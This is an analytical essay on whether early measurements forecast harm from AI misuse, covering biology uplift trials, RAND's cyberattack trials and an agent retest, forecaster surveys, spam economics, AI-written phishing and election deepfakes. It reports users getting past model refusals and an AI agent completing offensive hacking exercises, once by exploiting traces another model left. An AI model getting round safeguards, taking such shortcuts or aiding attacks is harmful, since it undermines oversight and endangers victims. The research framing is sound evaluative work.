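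The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the 6 who had only the internet, but none of the protocols was complete. Those written with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. So the model helped the experts, but their protocols still would not have worked. Anthropic points out that a large gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and its execution.

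The finer comparisons are weak evidence because the groups were so small. Ten biologists with an earlier model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 failures, and ten with its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The newer model probably wasn't worse. The difference could be due to luck, or to the Opus 4.5 group having four days instead of three to use their 16 hours.

Two later exercises with almost the same design show how unstable such results are. In both, teams of one biologist and one AI specialist had to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5 that two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. In September, Anthropic reported in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the specialists narrowly won, though graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists.

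Every team in these exercises had AI, so the exercises don't measure uplift. They do suggest that AI narrows the gap between a generalist and a specialist, at least on paper. But expertise still helped, according to the September card, because the model tended to give optimistic plans and made-up figures until someone challenged it, and users who didn't know how to challenge it carried the errors forward.

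*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that the amount of uplift may depend on the user's expertise. It also points to experts in neighbouring fields, who fall between novices and specialists and could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. They are probably the group most worth testing next, because they outnumber specialists, are better than novices at spotting mistakes, and were not included in Active Site's trial.

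### Cyberattacks and the short life of a null result

Cyberattacks are easier to study because participants can carry them out in full on practice machines. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a trial from RAND, a US research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people three multi-step attacks to complete, and half of the participants had AI chatbots from 2025.

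The effects on completing a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. For the easiest attack, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. This pattern fits the idea that AI helps beginners most, but it may also be due to chance.

AI helped novices most with the first steps. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, AI may raise the number of attempts (N) as well as p, because people who would have given up at once might make a serious attempt.

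Among participants who succeeded, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either. AI may also have changed who succeeded, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that the groups being compared are alike.

Unlike Active Site, RAND left the models' safeguards on. Half of the people with AI had a request refused at some point, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up at least three times. RAND's trial therefore measures what people could get from the products as sold, while Active Site's measures what the models could do for them if the safeguards failed. (In the desk study, nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safeguards, so the distinction may matter less than the companies would like.)

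RAND published these results on 28 May 2026 and a retest less than a month later. In the retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer by itself, using two models that were publicly available in April. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had had eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

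The null result was correct for people using the chatbots of 2025. It was out of date before RAND published it, because by the spring of 2026 a would-be attacker no longer needed to use a chatbot.

The retest had no human participants and no control group, so it is not a second uplift trial. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install the program could do the same. That seems reasonable for these exercises, since the person contributed so little. However, at least one run was easier than it should have been, because the model found traces left by a different model and used them to save time.

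Success in these exercises is also a long way from real harm. The practice systems had known kinds of weakness, and nobody was defending them. A real company may notice an intrusion and stop it, and its staff have AI too. Sperisen and colleagues say that tests now need active defenders. In an autonomous run in *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of professional-style security testing published in November, Claude Code, this time with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, failed to get into any machine on the internal network. Both the model and the target differed from RAND's, so it's impossible to say which explains the different result.

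The biology trial's results are also becoming outdated, though less dramatically. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Righetti suggests running a large trial about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between. Time and expertise are bigger obstacles to this than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and few teams know how to do it. It cost $1.9 million, less than one of the best-known biology benchmarks.

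Righetti's proposal works only if a company can correct its mistakes. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is dangerous, the company can tighten the safeguards. It can't do that with a model that people have already downloaded, so it would have to run the trial before releasing such a model.

Null results go out of date faster than positive ones. If AI from 2025 clearly helped people do something, AI from 2026 probably can too, but if it didn't help, the next model might. A positive result can also go out of date, as the radiological one did after Amazon changed its model, but that requires someone to intervene, while a null result can go out of date simply because models improve.

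### From uplift to expected harm

If a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the result still wouldn't show how many more people would be hurt. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to connect uplift to harm by surveying 77 forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the result of the Active Site trial before anyone knew it.

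| Median forecast of people finishing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than forecasters had expected, but the trial supports this less firmly than it seems to. It clearly refutes the forecast that 27 per cent of novices would finish with AI, which would have meant about 21 people instead of 4. However, the forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 per cent, a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's confidence interval. They may therefore have been right about how much AI would multiply a novice's chances.

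Survey respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when respondents assumed that a future trial would find that 25 per cent of novices succeed with AI and 5 per cent without it, a fivefold uplift. It rose to 1.3 per cent when they assumed that half would succeed with AI.

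A fivefold increase in skill therefore went with a little more than a twofold increase in risk. That makes sense if novices account for only part of the danger. If a third of the risk grew in proportion to their success rate and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The other two-thirds could come from laboratory accidents, governments and trained experts. But some forecasters may have reasoned differently, taking a fivefold uplift as a sign that AI had become more capable in general, and so more dangerous in the hands of experts too.

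This link from uplift to harm is a judgement, because nobody has a record of past years of high and low uplift, and the outbreaks that followed, from which to calculate it. The forecasters also disagreed widely, which a median does not show. A quarter of them put the risk in 2028 at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, after learning the result of the trial, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The answers were also closer together, which Parry and colleagues see as a sign of growing consensus. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people who read the same numbers tend to converge whether or not the numbers are right.

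The forecasters also expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7 per cent of novices with AI would finish in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Anyone with a laboratory and about $2 million could test those forecasts. The outbreak forecasts are mostly harder to test, because a single year without an outbreak would be consistent with nearly all of them.

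## Did the volume of spam foretell the harm from spam?

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, has a longer record than AI misuse, so we can compare what people feared from the early counts with what happened. When the US Congress passed a national spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act, in 2003, it warned that the growth of spam threatened the convenience and efficiency of email. It cited an estimate that spam made up more than half of all email, up from 7 per cent in 2001.

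By 2008, the count had risen to more than 120 billion spam messages a day, according to an industry estimate cited in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). Security companies put spam at nearly nine in ten emails around that time, and at a little under half in recent years. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes an economics paper as saying that spam forced mail servers to have more than five times the capacity they would otherwise need. If capacity grows in line with the number of messages, spam made up more than 80 per cent of them, which fits the higher of the security companies' figures.

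Spam didn't ruin email. Spammers were still sending about 100 billion messages a day in 2012, but email providers stopped the great majority before they reached even a junk folder, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012).

### 350 million emails and 28 sales

For years, nobody outside the spam business knew how often spam led to a sale. IBM's Joshua Corman was widely quoted as saying that spam from the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues collected their own data because they knew of no public data that could confirm or refute his claim.

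Storm's operators sent orders to the hijacked computers through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of those machines. They changed the links in some of the spam that passed through, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. One of the three campaigns advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, a "postcard" campaign and one for April Fool's Day, tried to trick people into running a program that would add their computers to Storm.

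| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy campaign produced one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers saw only about 1.5 per cent of Storm's activity, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign made about $7,000 a day. Corman's claim of "millions" a day covered all of Storm's spam, not just this campaign, but it is still hundreds of times that estimate.

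With only 28 sales, the true rate could easily be anywhere from one sale per 9 million emails to one per 19 million, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other spam. Rates varied widely even within their study, where an email in the postcard or April Fool campaign was roughly 50 to 70 times as likely to succeed as a pharmacy email. Even a perfect count of messages would therefore have been a poor guide to harm unless one also knew what the messages contained.

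A sale is also not necessarily a loss for the buyer. Some of the same researchers later ordered goods from shops advertised in spam and received real products, including tablets from India and imitation brand-name goods from China. Bad medicine may have harmed some buyers, but others presumably got what they wanted.

The purchases also showed that the trade depended on a few banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer could replace a blocked web address for less than a dollar and choose among thousands of hosting companies, but opening a new bank account to accept card payments took days or weeks. The researchers kept ordering for another four months, and many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the study.

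The researchers suggested that US banks could refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. This would cut spammers' income without blocking any email, so the number of messages would not change at first. One person in the spam trade later complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

### Why filters break the link

Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send spam to their own test accounts. About 1 in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, on a slightly permissive setting, let through about 1 in 760.

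In the equation H = N × p × L, a filter lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If filters never changed, harm would still rise and fall with N, the number of emails, though at a lower level. But filters improve, and spammers respond by sending more emails.

If a spammer wants to reach 1,000 inboxes and filters let through one email in 100, the spammer has to send 100,000 emails. If better filters let through only one in 1,000, reaching the same number of inboxes takes a million emails. The volume of spam has risen tenfold, but the harm hasn't changed. Kanich and colleagues say that filters did force spammers to send more, so part of the growth in spam was probably a sign that filters were working.

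Spammers could respond this way because email is cheap. Sending a million spam messages cost a little under $80 at retail prices, while advertisers paid $250 to $1,000 to post a thousand letters. But at the retail price for spam, sending the pharmacy campaign would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what its 28 sales brought in. The researchers think Storm's operators were probably running the campaign themselves, on computers they had already hijacked.

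Filters also varied from place to place. The United States received far more of the spam than any other country but had the lowest response rate, while India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest. Kanich and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the quality of filtering and how much users knew about spam. The totals support this. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 pharmacy emails would have reached an inbox, and nearly half the recipients would have had to click to produce the 10,522 visits. Most of the visitors must have had weaker filters or looked in their junk folders.

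A single spammer could also change the count. When the authorities or internet companies shut down one big spammer in 2009, global email traffic fell by a third, according to Conversable Economist. Most people probably noticed a much smaller change, because filters were already hiding nearly all of that spam from them.

### The cost of all that email

There is a good argument that volume mattered anyway. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost Americans alone about $100 for every dollar it earned worldwide. Counting only sales would have missed nearly all of this harm.

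Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, says the $20 billion consists mainly of the cost to users, based on the spam that gets past filters, and the cost of technology. Mail servers have to deal with every message that arrives, so the technology cost should follow volume fairly closely. Lawmakers who saw the counts in 2003 and expected spam to become a heavy burden on email were right.

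Those who warned that spam could ruin email if nobody acted may also have been right. Rao and Reiley say the cost would have been much higher if companies hadn't invested in anti-spam technology, and rising volume was an obvious reason to invest. If so, the count was a useful warning, and acting on it helped prevent the worst outcome.

But the count of spam was a good guide only to harm spread thinly over many people, and could not have shown who would lose their savings. The $20 billion came to a little over $60 per American, much of it in small amounts of wasted time and in spending on defence, which Anderson and colleagues keep separate from victims' losses.

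Malware is a stronger reason to care about volume. Kanich and colleagues estimate that the campaigns Storm used to spread itself could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day to its network. The operators could use those computers to send more spam, collect email addresses from their hard drives or knock websites offline. More malware emails would have meant more hijacked computers, at least until filters caught up. But this is a reason to count emails that spread malware rather than all spam, because the pharmacy campaign, which hijacked no computers, sent nearly three times as many emails as the two malware campaigns together.

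### Frauds that need only one email

In *business email compromise*, a criminal takes over or imitates an email account that the victim trusts and asks for a payment. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was about to buy a property received an email that appeared to come from the company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to an account that a criminal had chosen. The FBI got the account frozen and found that its owner was also a fraud victim, whom scammers had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

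The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. At the rate Storm's pharmacy campaign earned money, bringing in $123,000 would take about 16 billion emails, or roughly three hours of all the spam sent worldwide in 2008.

This fraud barely affects a count of messages. Even if each of the 24,768 cases had taken 1,000 emails, including failed attempts on other people, the year's total would be about 25 million, or one five-thousandth of the spam sent in a single day in 2008. Filters also have more trouble catching it. A filter can recognise a pharmacy advertisement because millions of people receive something similar, but a request to change the bank details on one invoice looks like ordinary business, and sometimes comes from a colleague's real account.

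The volume of spam therefore gave no useful warning of how large these losses would be or who would suffer them. The figures don't show that better filters drove criminals from spam to targeted fraud, since a fraud that brings in $123,000 at a time would attract criminals however profitable pharmacy spam was.

### AI now writes half of spam

By April 2025, language models were writing at least 51 per cent of spam, according to a study by the email security company Barracuda with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a language model wrote an email, but spammers almost certainly didn't use language models before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers could therefore use older emails to check how often detection software wrongly flagged human writing. All three detectors they tried found a steady rise in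 the share of spam written by language models, and the 51 per cent comes from the most precise one.

This is much better evidence than the projection of 8 million deepfakes, but it covers only emails that Barracuda caught. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

People soon began quoting the figure without its qualifications. TechRadar claimed in a headline that AI was writing "almost all" junk mail. In 2026, a page on Barracuda's own website gave 51 per cent as the AI-generated share of all spam detected between February 2022 and April 2025. That can't be right, because the share was close to zero for the first nine months and reached 51 per cent only at the end. The statistic has its own entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious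 Emails* (2025), as does the growth rate for deepfakes.

The AI-written share of spam doesn't measure how much spam is sent. If spammers sent the same emails as before but had ChatGPT correct the grammar, that share could go from zero to 51 per cent with no more people hurt. Attackers do seem to use AI mainly to polish their text and to test which wordings get past filters and persuade more people to click. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports the study's lead author as saying that attackers are improving their emails, not changing their strategy.

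*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors behind the study, isn't worried about AI-written spam as long as it remains text. He is more concerned about criminals adding cloned voices to business email compromise, a type of fraud in which AI wrote only about 14 per cent of the emails in the study.

### Personalised phishing and the losses so far

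Trials can show whether an AI-written email works better than a human-written one. The largest, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, involved 7,700 people. The researchers used each person's email address to find personal information about them on the web, then had a language model write an email based on it. People clicked almost three times as often on these emails as on generic ones. They clicked on generic emails about as often whether a person or a language model had written them.

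So the gain came from tailoring the email to its reader, not from AI's prose. This suggests that the polishing that Barracuda found does little to increase p, although it may help a spammer who writes poor English more than it helped the researchers. Tailoring could matter a great deal, because it used to take a person's time and AI made it very cheap in the trial.

Business email compromise was already tailored by hand, so the threefold gain over generic emails doesn't apply to it. A closer comparison is a 2024 experiment with phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the recipient's organisation. AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals, according to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of research. If AI only matches a skilled writer, it will mostly increase the number of good attempts. The same survey describes a study that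 used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised phishing messages for more than 600 British members of parliament. The study shows how cheaply AI can produce such messages, but not how many politicians would have fallen for them.

Clicks also don't measure losses directly. In the Storm campaigns, about one in 12 visitors ran the malicious program, but only one in 376 tried to buy from the pharmacy. Tripling the clicks triples the harm only if the new visitors are as easy to fool as the old ones and banks and employers don't stop a larger share of the payments.

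The FBI's figures for the years in which AI-written email spread are mixed.

| Complaints to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing: complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing and spoofing: losses | $19 million | $70 million | $216 million |
| Business email compromise: complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise: losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |

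Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the losses rose more than 11-fold. The trend in losses is hard to trust, because people aged 60 or over made 1 per cent of the complaints in 2023 and 25 per cent in 2025. Older people can't have become so much more exposed to phishing in two years, so the FBI probably changed how it sorts complaints or records ages, or began to receive complaints from different people. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI has led to fewer but far more convincing emails, and only $10 million of the $216 million in losses came from complaints that mentioned AI.

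The figures for business email compromise look more consistent, and they show little change. Losses rose by 3 per cent in two years, less than inflation. Complaints rose by 15 per cent and the average loss fell by about 10 per cent. Criminals might be using AI to target smaller victims who weren't worth the effort before, but complaints about most other crimes also rose, so people may just be reporting more.

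The flat losses don't prove that AI made no difference, since they might have fallen without it. Banks and companies were also improving their defences, and people apparently still wrote most of the fraudulent emails that Barracuda caught in April 2025. But a forecast of losses based on the AI-written share of spam would have predicted a steep rise in the costliest kind of email fraud, and no such rise had occurred by the end of 2025.

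## Did deepfakes do the harm that was forecast?

Forecasters expected several kinds of harm from deepfakes, but hardly any estimated how much. Their most prominent warnings were about elections, while the best-documented harms so far are from sexual images of women and girls, and from fraud.

### What the forecasts rested on

Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), made the most influential early forecast. In *Deep Fakes*, they warned that someone could release a fake video of a candidate too close to a vote for anyone to debunk it in time. They wrote that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

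Chesney and Citron posted their first draft in July 2018, five months before Deeptrace first counted deepfakes, so they relied on argument and analogy. They reasoned that many people wanted to sway elections but were held back mostly by a lack of means, which better software would supply. One of their examples was Russia's operation against Emmanuel Macron in the 2017 French election. It failed partly because the stolen and altered documents weren't damaging enough, and partly because the hackers released them early enough for journalists to find the flaws. A convincing fake video on the eve of the vote might have worked better.

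This is a reasonable argument, but it includes no estimate of when fakes will make a difference in an election, how often, or by how much. "Sooner or later" is consistent with any number of elections in which no fake makes a difference.

Chesney and Citron also foresaw harm to private individuals, which they discussed before harm to elections. They expected blackmail with fake nudes, fake kidnappings backed by synthetic audio, and sexual videos of former partners and classmates, mostly women. They mentioned a man who had already made a video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her social media accounts.

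The best-known later forecast is the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024*, which ranked misinformation and disinformation first among 34 global risks for the next two years. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in September and October 2023, who rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 and gave misinformation and disinformation an average of 4.7. Respondents also picked up to five risks they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53 per cent included AI-generated misinformation.

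The survey measured how worried experts were, and the top-ranked risk covered all false information, AI-generated or not. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 29th. The report warned that misinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes". In an article about the report, the World Economic Forum (2024) said more definitely that misinformation would present "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". The report's chapter on false information covered deepfake pornography in half a sentence.

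### What Deeptrace's census got right

Unlike a forecast, Deeptrace's 2019 count of 14,678 deepfake videos showed what people were already making. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), the company's full report, found 13,254 of the videos on nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography and another 802 on mainstream pornography sites. The remaining 622, or 4 per cent, were not pornographic.

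The search method favoured pornography. On YouTube, for example, the researchers counted only channels that specialised in deepfakes, because a keyword search mostly returned videos about deepfakes. But the pornographic share would fall to half only if they had missed more than 13,000 non-pornographic deepfakes, over 20 for each one they found. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most deepfake videos on the public web were pornographic, though the figure of 96 per cent may be too high.

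The number of deepfake videos rose by 84 per cent from 7,964 in seven months, while the pornographic share stayed at 96 per cent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

One could use this census to forecast harm from what the videos showed or from how fast their number was growing. The growth rate worked for a while as a forecast of the number of videos. A rise of 84 per cent every seven months would have given about 38,000 videos by June 2020, and the company found 49,081. Continued to the end of 2025, the same rate gives about 12 million. The much-quoted figure of 8 million is fairly close but doesn't confirm this forecast, because it is probably an extrapolation too. The growth rate also couldn't forecast the amount of harm, because nobody had measured the harm in 2019 to provide a starting figure.

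The content of the videos was more informative. All the subjects the researchers identified in pornographic deepfakes were women, and sexual abuse did become one of the main harms. Tech Times (2019) quoted Henry Ajder, who led the research, as saying that the debate was all about politics or fraud while "deepfake pornography is a very real, very current phenomenon".

But 99 per cent of the women in those videos were actresses, singers or other entertainers. The ten most frequent targets appeared more than 1,300 times in total. Someone relying on the census would have expected later victims to be celebrities, but many were schoolgirls.

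The same report contained a better clue to that. DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds, whereas one service that made deepfake videos needed 250 photos and two days. DeepNude's website launched on 23 June and had 545,162 visits by the end of the month. After its creators took the app down, other people kept distributing copies. The census left out DeepNude's output because it counted only videos, but the app showed that ordinary women would soon be as easy to target as famous ones, and that many people were interested in doing it.

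The census also found that K-pop singers made up a quarter of the people in the pornographic videos. According to Quartz, this surprised the researchers, who had searched only the English-language internet. South Korea later had the best-known wave of deepfake abuse in schools. The census finding may have been an early sign of that abuse, or it may be a coincidence, since the singers also have fans all over the world.

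The types of deepfake in the early count therefore predicted one kind of harm, pornography, better than the count's growth predicted the amount of harm. This took little foresight, because pornography was already the main use of deepfakes in 2019 and a forecaster only had to assume this would continue. The same assumption would have missed voice fraud, since a scam call leaves no video on a website to count.

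### Did researchers prepare for the wrong harm?

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that the people who build deepfake detectors prepared for political videos while the harm came from elsewhere. Raza names voice-clone fraud and *non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII), sexual images that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. The evidence is a classification of 438 research papers on detection from 2017 to 2025. Forty-nine of them addressed no particular threat, and the other 389 divided like this:

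| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap or talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| NCII made by the victim's peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and video streams | 0 | 0% |

Raza sorted the papers by applying keyword rules to their titles and abstracts, and didn't check a sample by hand. When a paper tied between the public-figure category and another, Raza counted it in the other. Raza estimates that the public-figure share would still be about half if every doubtful paper belonged elsewhere.

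A more serious problem is that Raza puts papers in the category if they mainly test their detectors on certain standard collections of videos or images. Raza lists ten of these collections but describes only two as showing public figures or celebrities. Three others used actors. A detector trained on actors' faces simply detects swapped faces, and might work as well on a fake of somebody's neighbour as on a fake of a senator. Raza replies that none of the papers tested whether these detectors work on NCII, live calls or messaging apps. That is a real gap, but, as Raza accepts, it doesn't show that the detectors would fail.

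The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on papers. Raza's chart compares the number of papers with two measures of harm. One is the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made child abuse videos, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. This count doesn't show who made the videos, so it can't establish that classmates and other peers are the main problem. It also starts so low that almost any other line would look flat beside it.

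The other measure is the number of FBI complaints that mention synthetic media. Raza says these rose more than tenfold over several years, with losses "in the billions". But the FBI has used its AI label only for 2025, when the losses under it were $893 million. For surveys of victims, Raza cites a literature review from 2018, which is too early to measure the effect of deepfakes.

Raza claims only to show the direction of the mismatch, and is probably right about that. Hardly anyone seems to have tested detectors on a live scam call or in a school group chat. However, a shortage of detection papers doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of protection. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her already knows it is fake. She needs someone to remove it and stop them. Researchers also can't legally collect AI-made child abuse images to train a detector, as Raza points out.

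### The elections of 2024

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate in California had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Other cases were parodies, or chatbots that gave wrong answers about voting.

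Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar material without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. They also point to "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. A US project that documented election misinformation found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content.

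This is good evidence that AI was responsible for little of the harm from these fakes, because people could have made them without it. Kapoor and Narayanan didn't measure the fakes' effect on voters, so their evidence doesn't show how much harm the fakes did. The cost argument also works best for a single fake meant for everyone. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for one video, but not for each of 10,000 videos aimed at different voters. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that getting people to see and believe a fake is harder than making one.

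*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests why so many political deepfakes weren't deceptive. Influencers, consultants and other creators made it obvious that they were using AI, or used it to promote their own side, because passing fakes off as real carried legal risks and could damage their reputations.

Other lists are longer. One by the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, had 133 entries. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), a study by an international panel of researchers, had 215 incidents. It covered 50 countries, four-fifths of which had at least one incident. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes all 215 as deepfake disinformation, but IPIE (2025) says they include every reported political use of generative AI, even voter targeting. These lists rely largely on press reports, so they could easily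 miss a fake that circulated only in private chat groups.

Researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI-made content changed the result of any major election that year, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*.

The closest thing to the scenario that Chesney and Citron described happened a year earlier, in Slovakia. During the media silence before the September 2023 election, an audio recording spread in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Fact-checkers identified it as fake from its context. His party came second, about five percentage points behind the winner. If the recording changed which party came first, it must have moved the equivalent of about one voter in 40 from his party to the winner's. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know who heard it and how those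 people had planned to vote.

Raza's claim that political deepfakes changed no election covers only video, and the paper classifies the Slovak recording under cloned voices. Separating video from audio makes sense for a paper about which detectors to build. But it removes the strongest counterexample from the political category, even though fake audio harms the voters it misleads no less than fake video does.

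### Spending and missing labels in 2026

AI-made political advertising had become a large business by the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024. That puts the 2024 total at only about $60,000, so the multiple mainly reflects how few people were buying such ads, or identifying them, two years earlier.

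Spending on promotion is a better measure than a count of videos because it is closer to the size of the audience. However, the total covers very different uses of AI, from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas (Fortune, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Fortune also reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 per cent of which didn't disclose it.

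Labels are often missing on social media too. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and experts examined 500 of them. Among the posts that the experts judged to be deepfakes on sensitive subjects, only 33 per cent had a label from the platform. The median number of views was 160,000. (Their definition followed EU law and included realistic fakes made without AI.)

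None of these figures measures an effect on votes. A person who watches an unlabelled fake may not believe it, may already support the candidate it favours, or may not vote. The midterm figures show that campaigns paid for AI-made ads and often didn't say so, which is a reason to enforce disclosure rules.

### Could there be an effect that nobody saw?

The lack of a decisive case doesn't show that deepfakes had no effect. Suppose 10 million people vote, the winner leads by 300,000, and a fake recording changes 50,000 votes. The recording has deceived many people, but the result is the same, so the election won't appear on any list of elections that a deepfake decided.

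Polls would probably miss it too. Those 50,000 votes are half a percent of the total. To distinguish a shift that small from chance, polls before and after the recording would each need about 77,000 respondents, many times more than an ordinary poll has. Even then, other events that week could explain the shift.

Deepfakes can also do political damage without changing votes, as *Brave New Ballot*, a report by the international election-support organisation IFES, says of generative AI in general. Chesney and Citron predicted that liars would dismiss real recordings as fake, which they called the "liar's dividend". People can also sincerely mistake real recordings for fakes. In Gabon, the government released a video of President Ali Bongo at the end of 2018, after he had been out of sight for months. Many people thought he looked odd and decided it was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted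 a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and the government said that Bongo had had a stroke.

Deeptrace presented two cases, one in Gabon and a sex tape in Malaysia, as landmark examples of deepfakes damaging politics, but experts found no manipulation in either. If the experts were right, even a perfect count of deepfakes would have left out both cases. A count of material can't measure the harm caused when people suspect that genuine material is fake.

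These arguments mean that deepfakes may have had a small effect on elections, but they are not evidence of a large one. A fake that moved a tenth of the electorate would have shown up in ordinary polls. The arguments also support Chesney and Citron's expectation of an occasional decisive fake more than the World Economic Forum's warning of radical disruption within two years.

The warnings may also have prevented some of the harm. Raza rejects this explanation because journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught the known fakes, with little help from detection software. That is a good reason to doubt that detectors prevented a disaster, but the journalists and fact-checkers had also heard the warnings, which may have made them quicker to suspect a fake.

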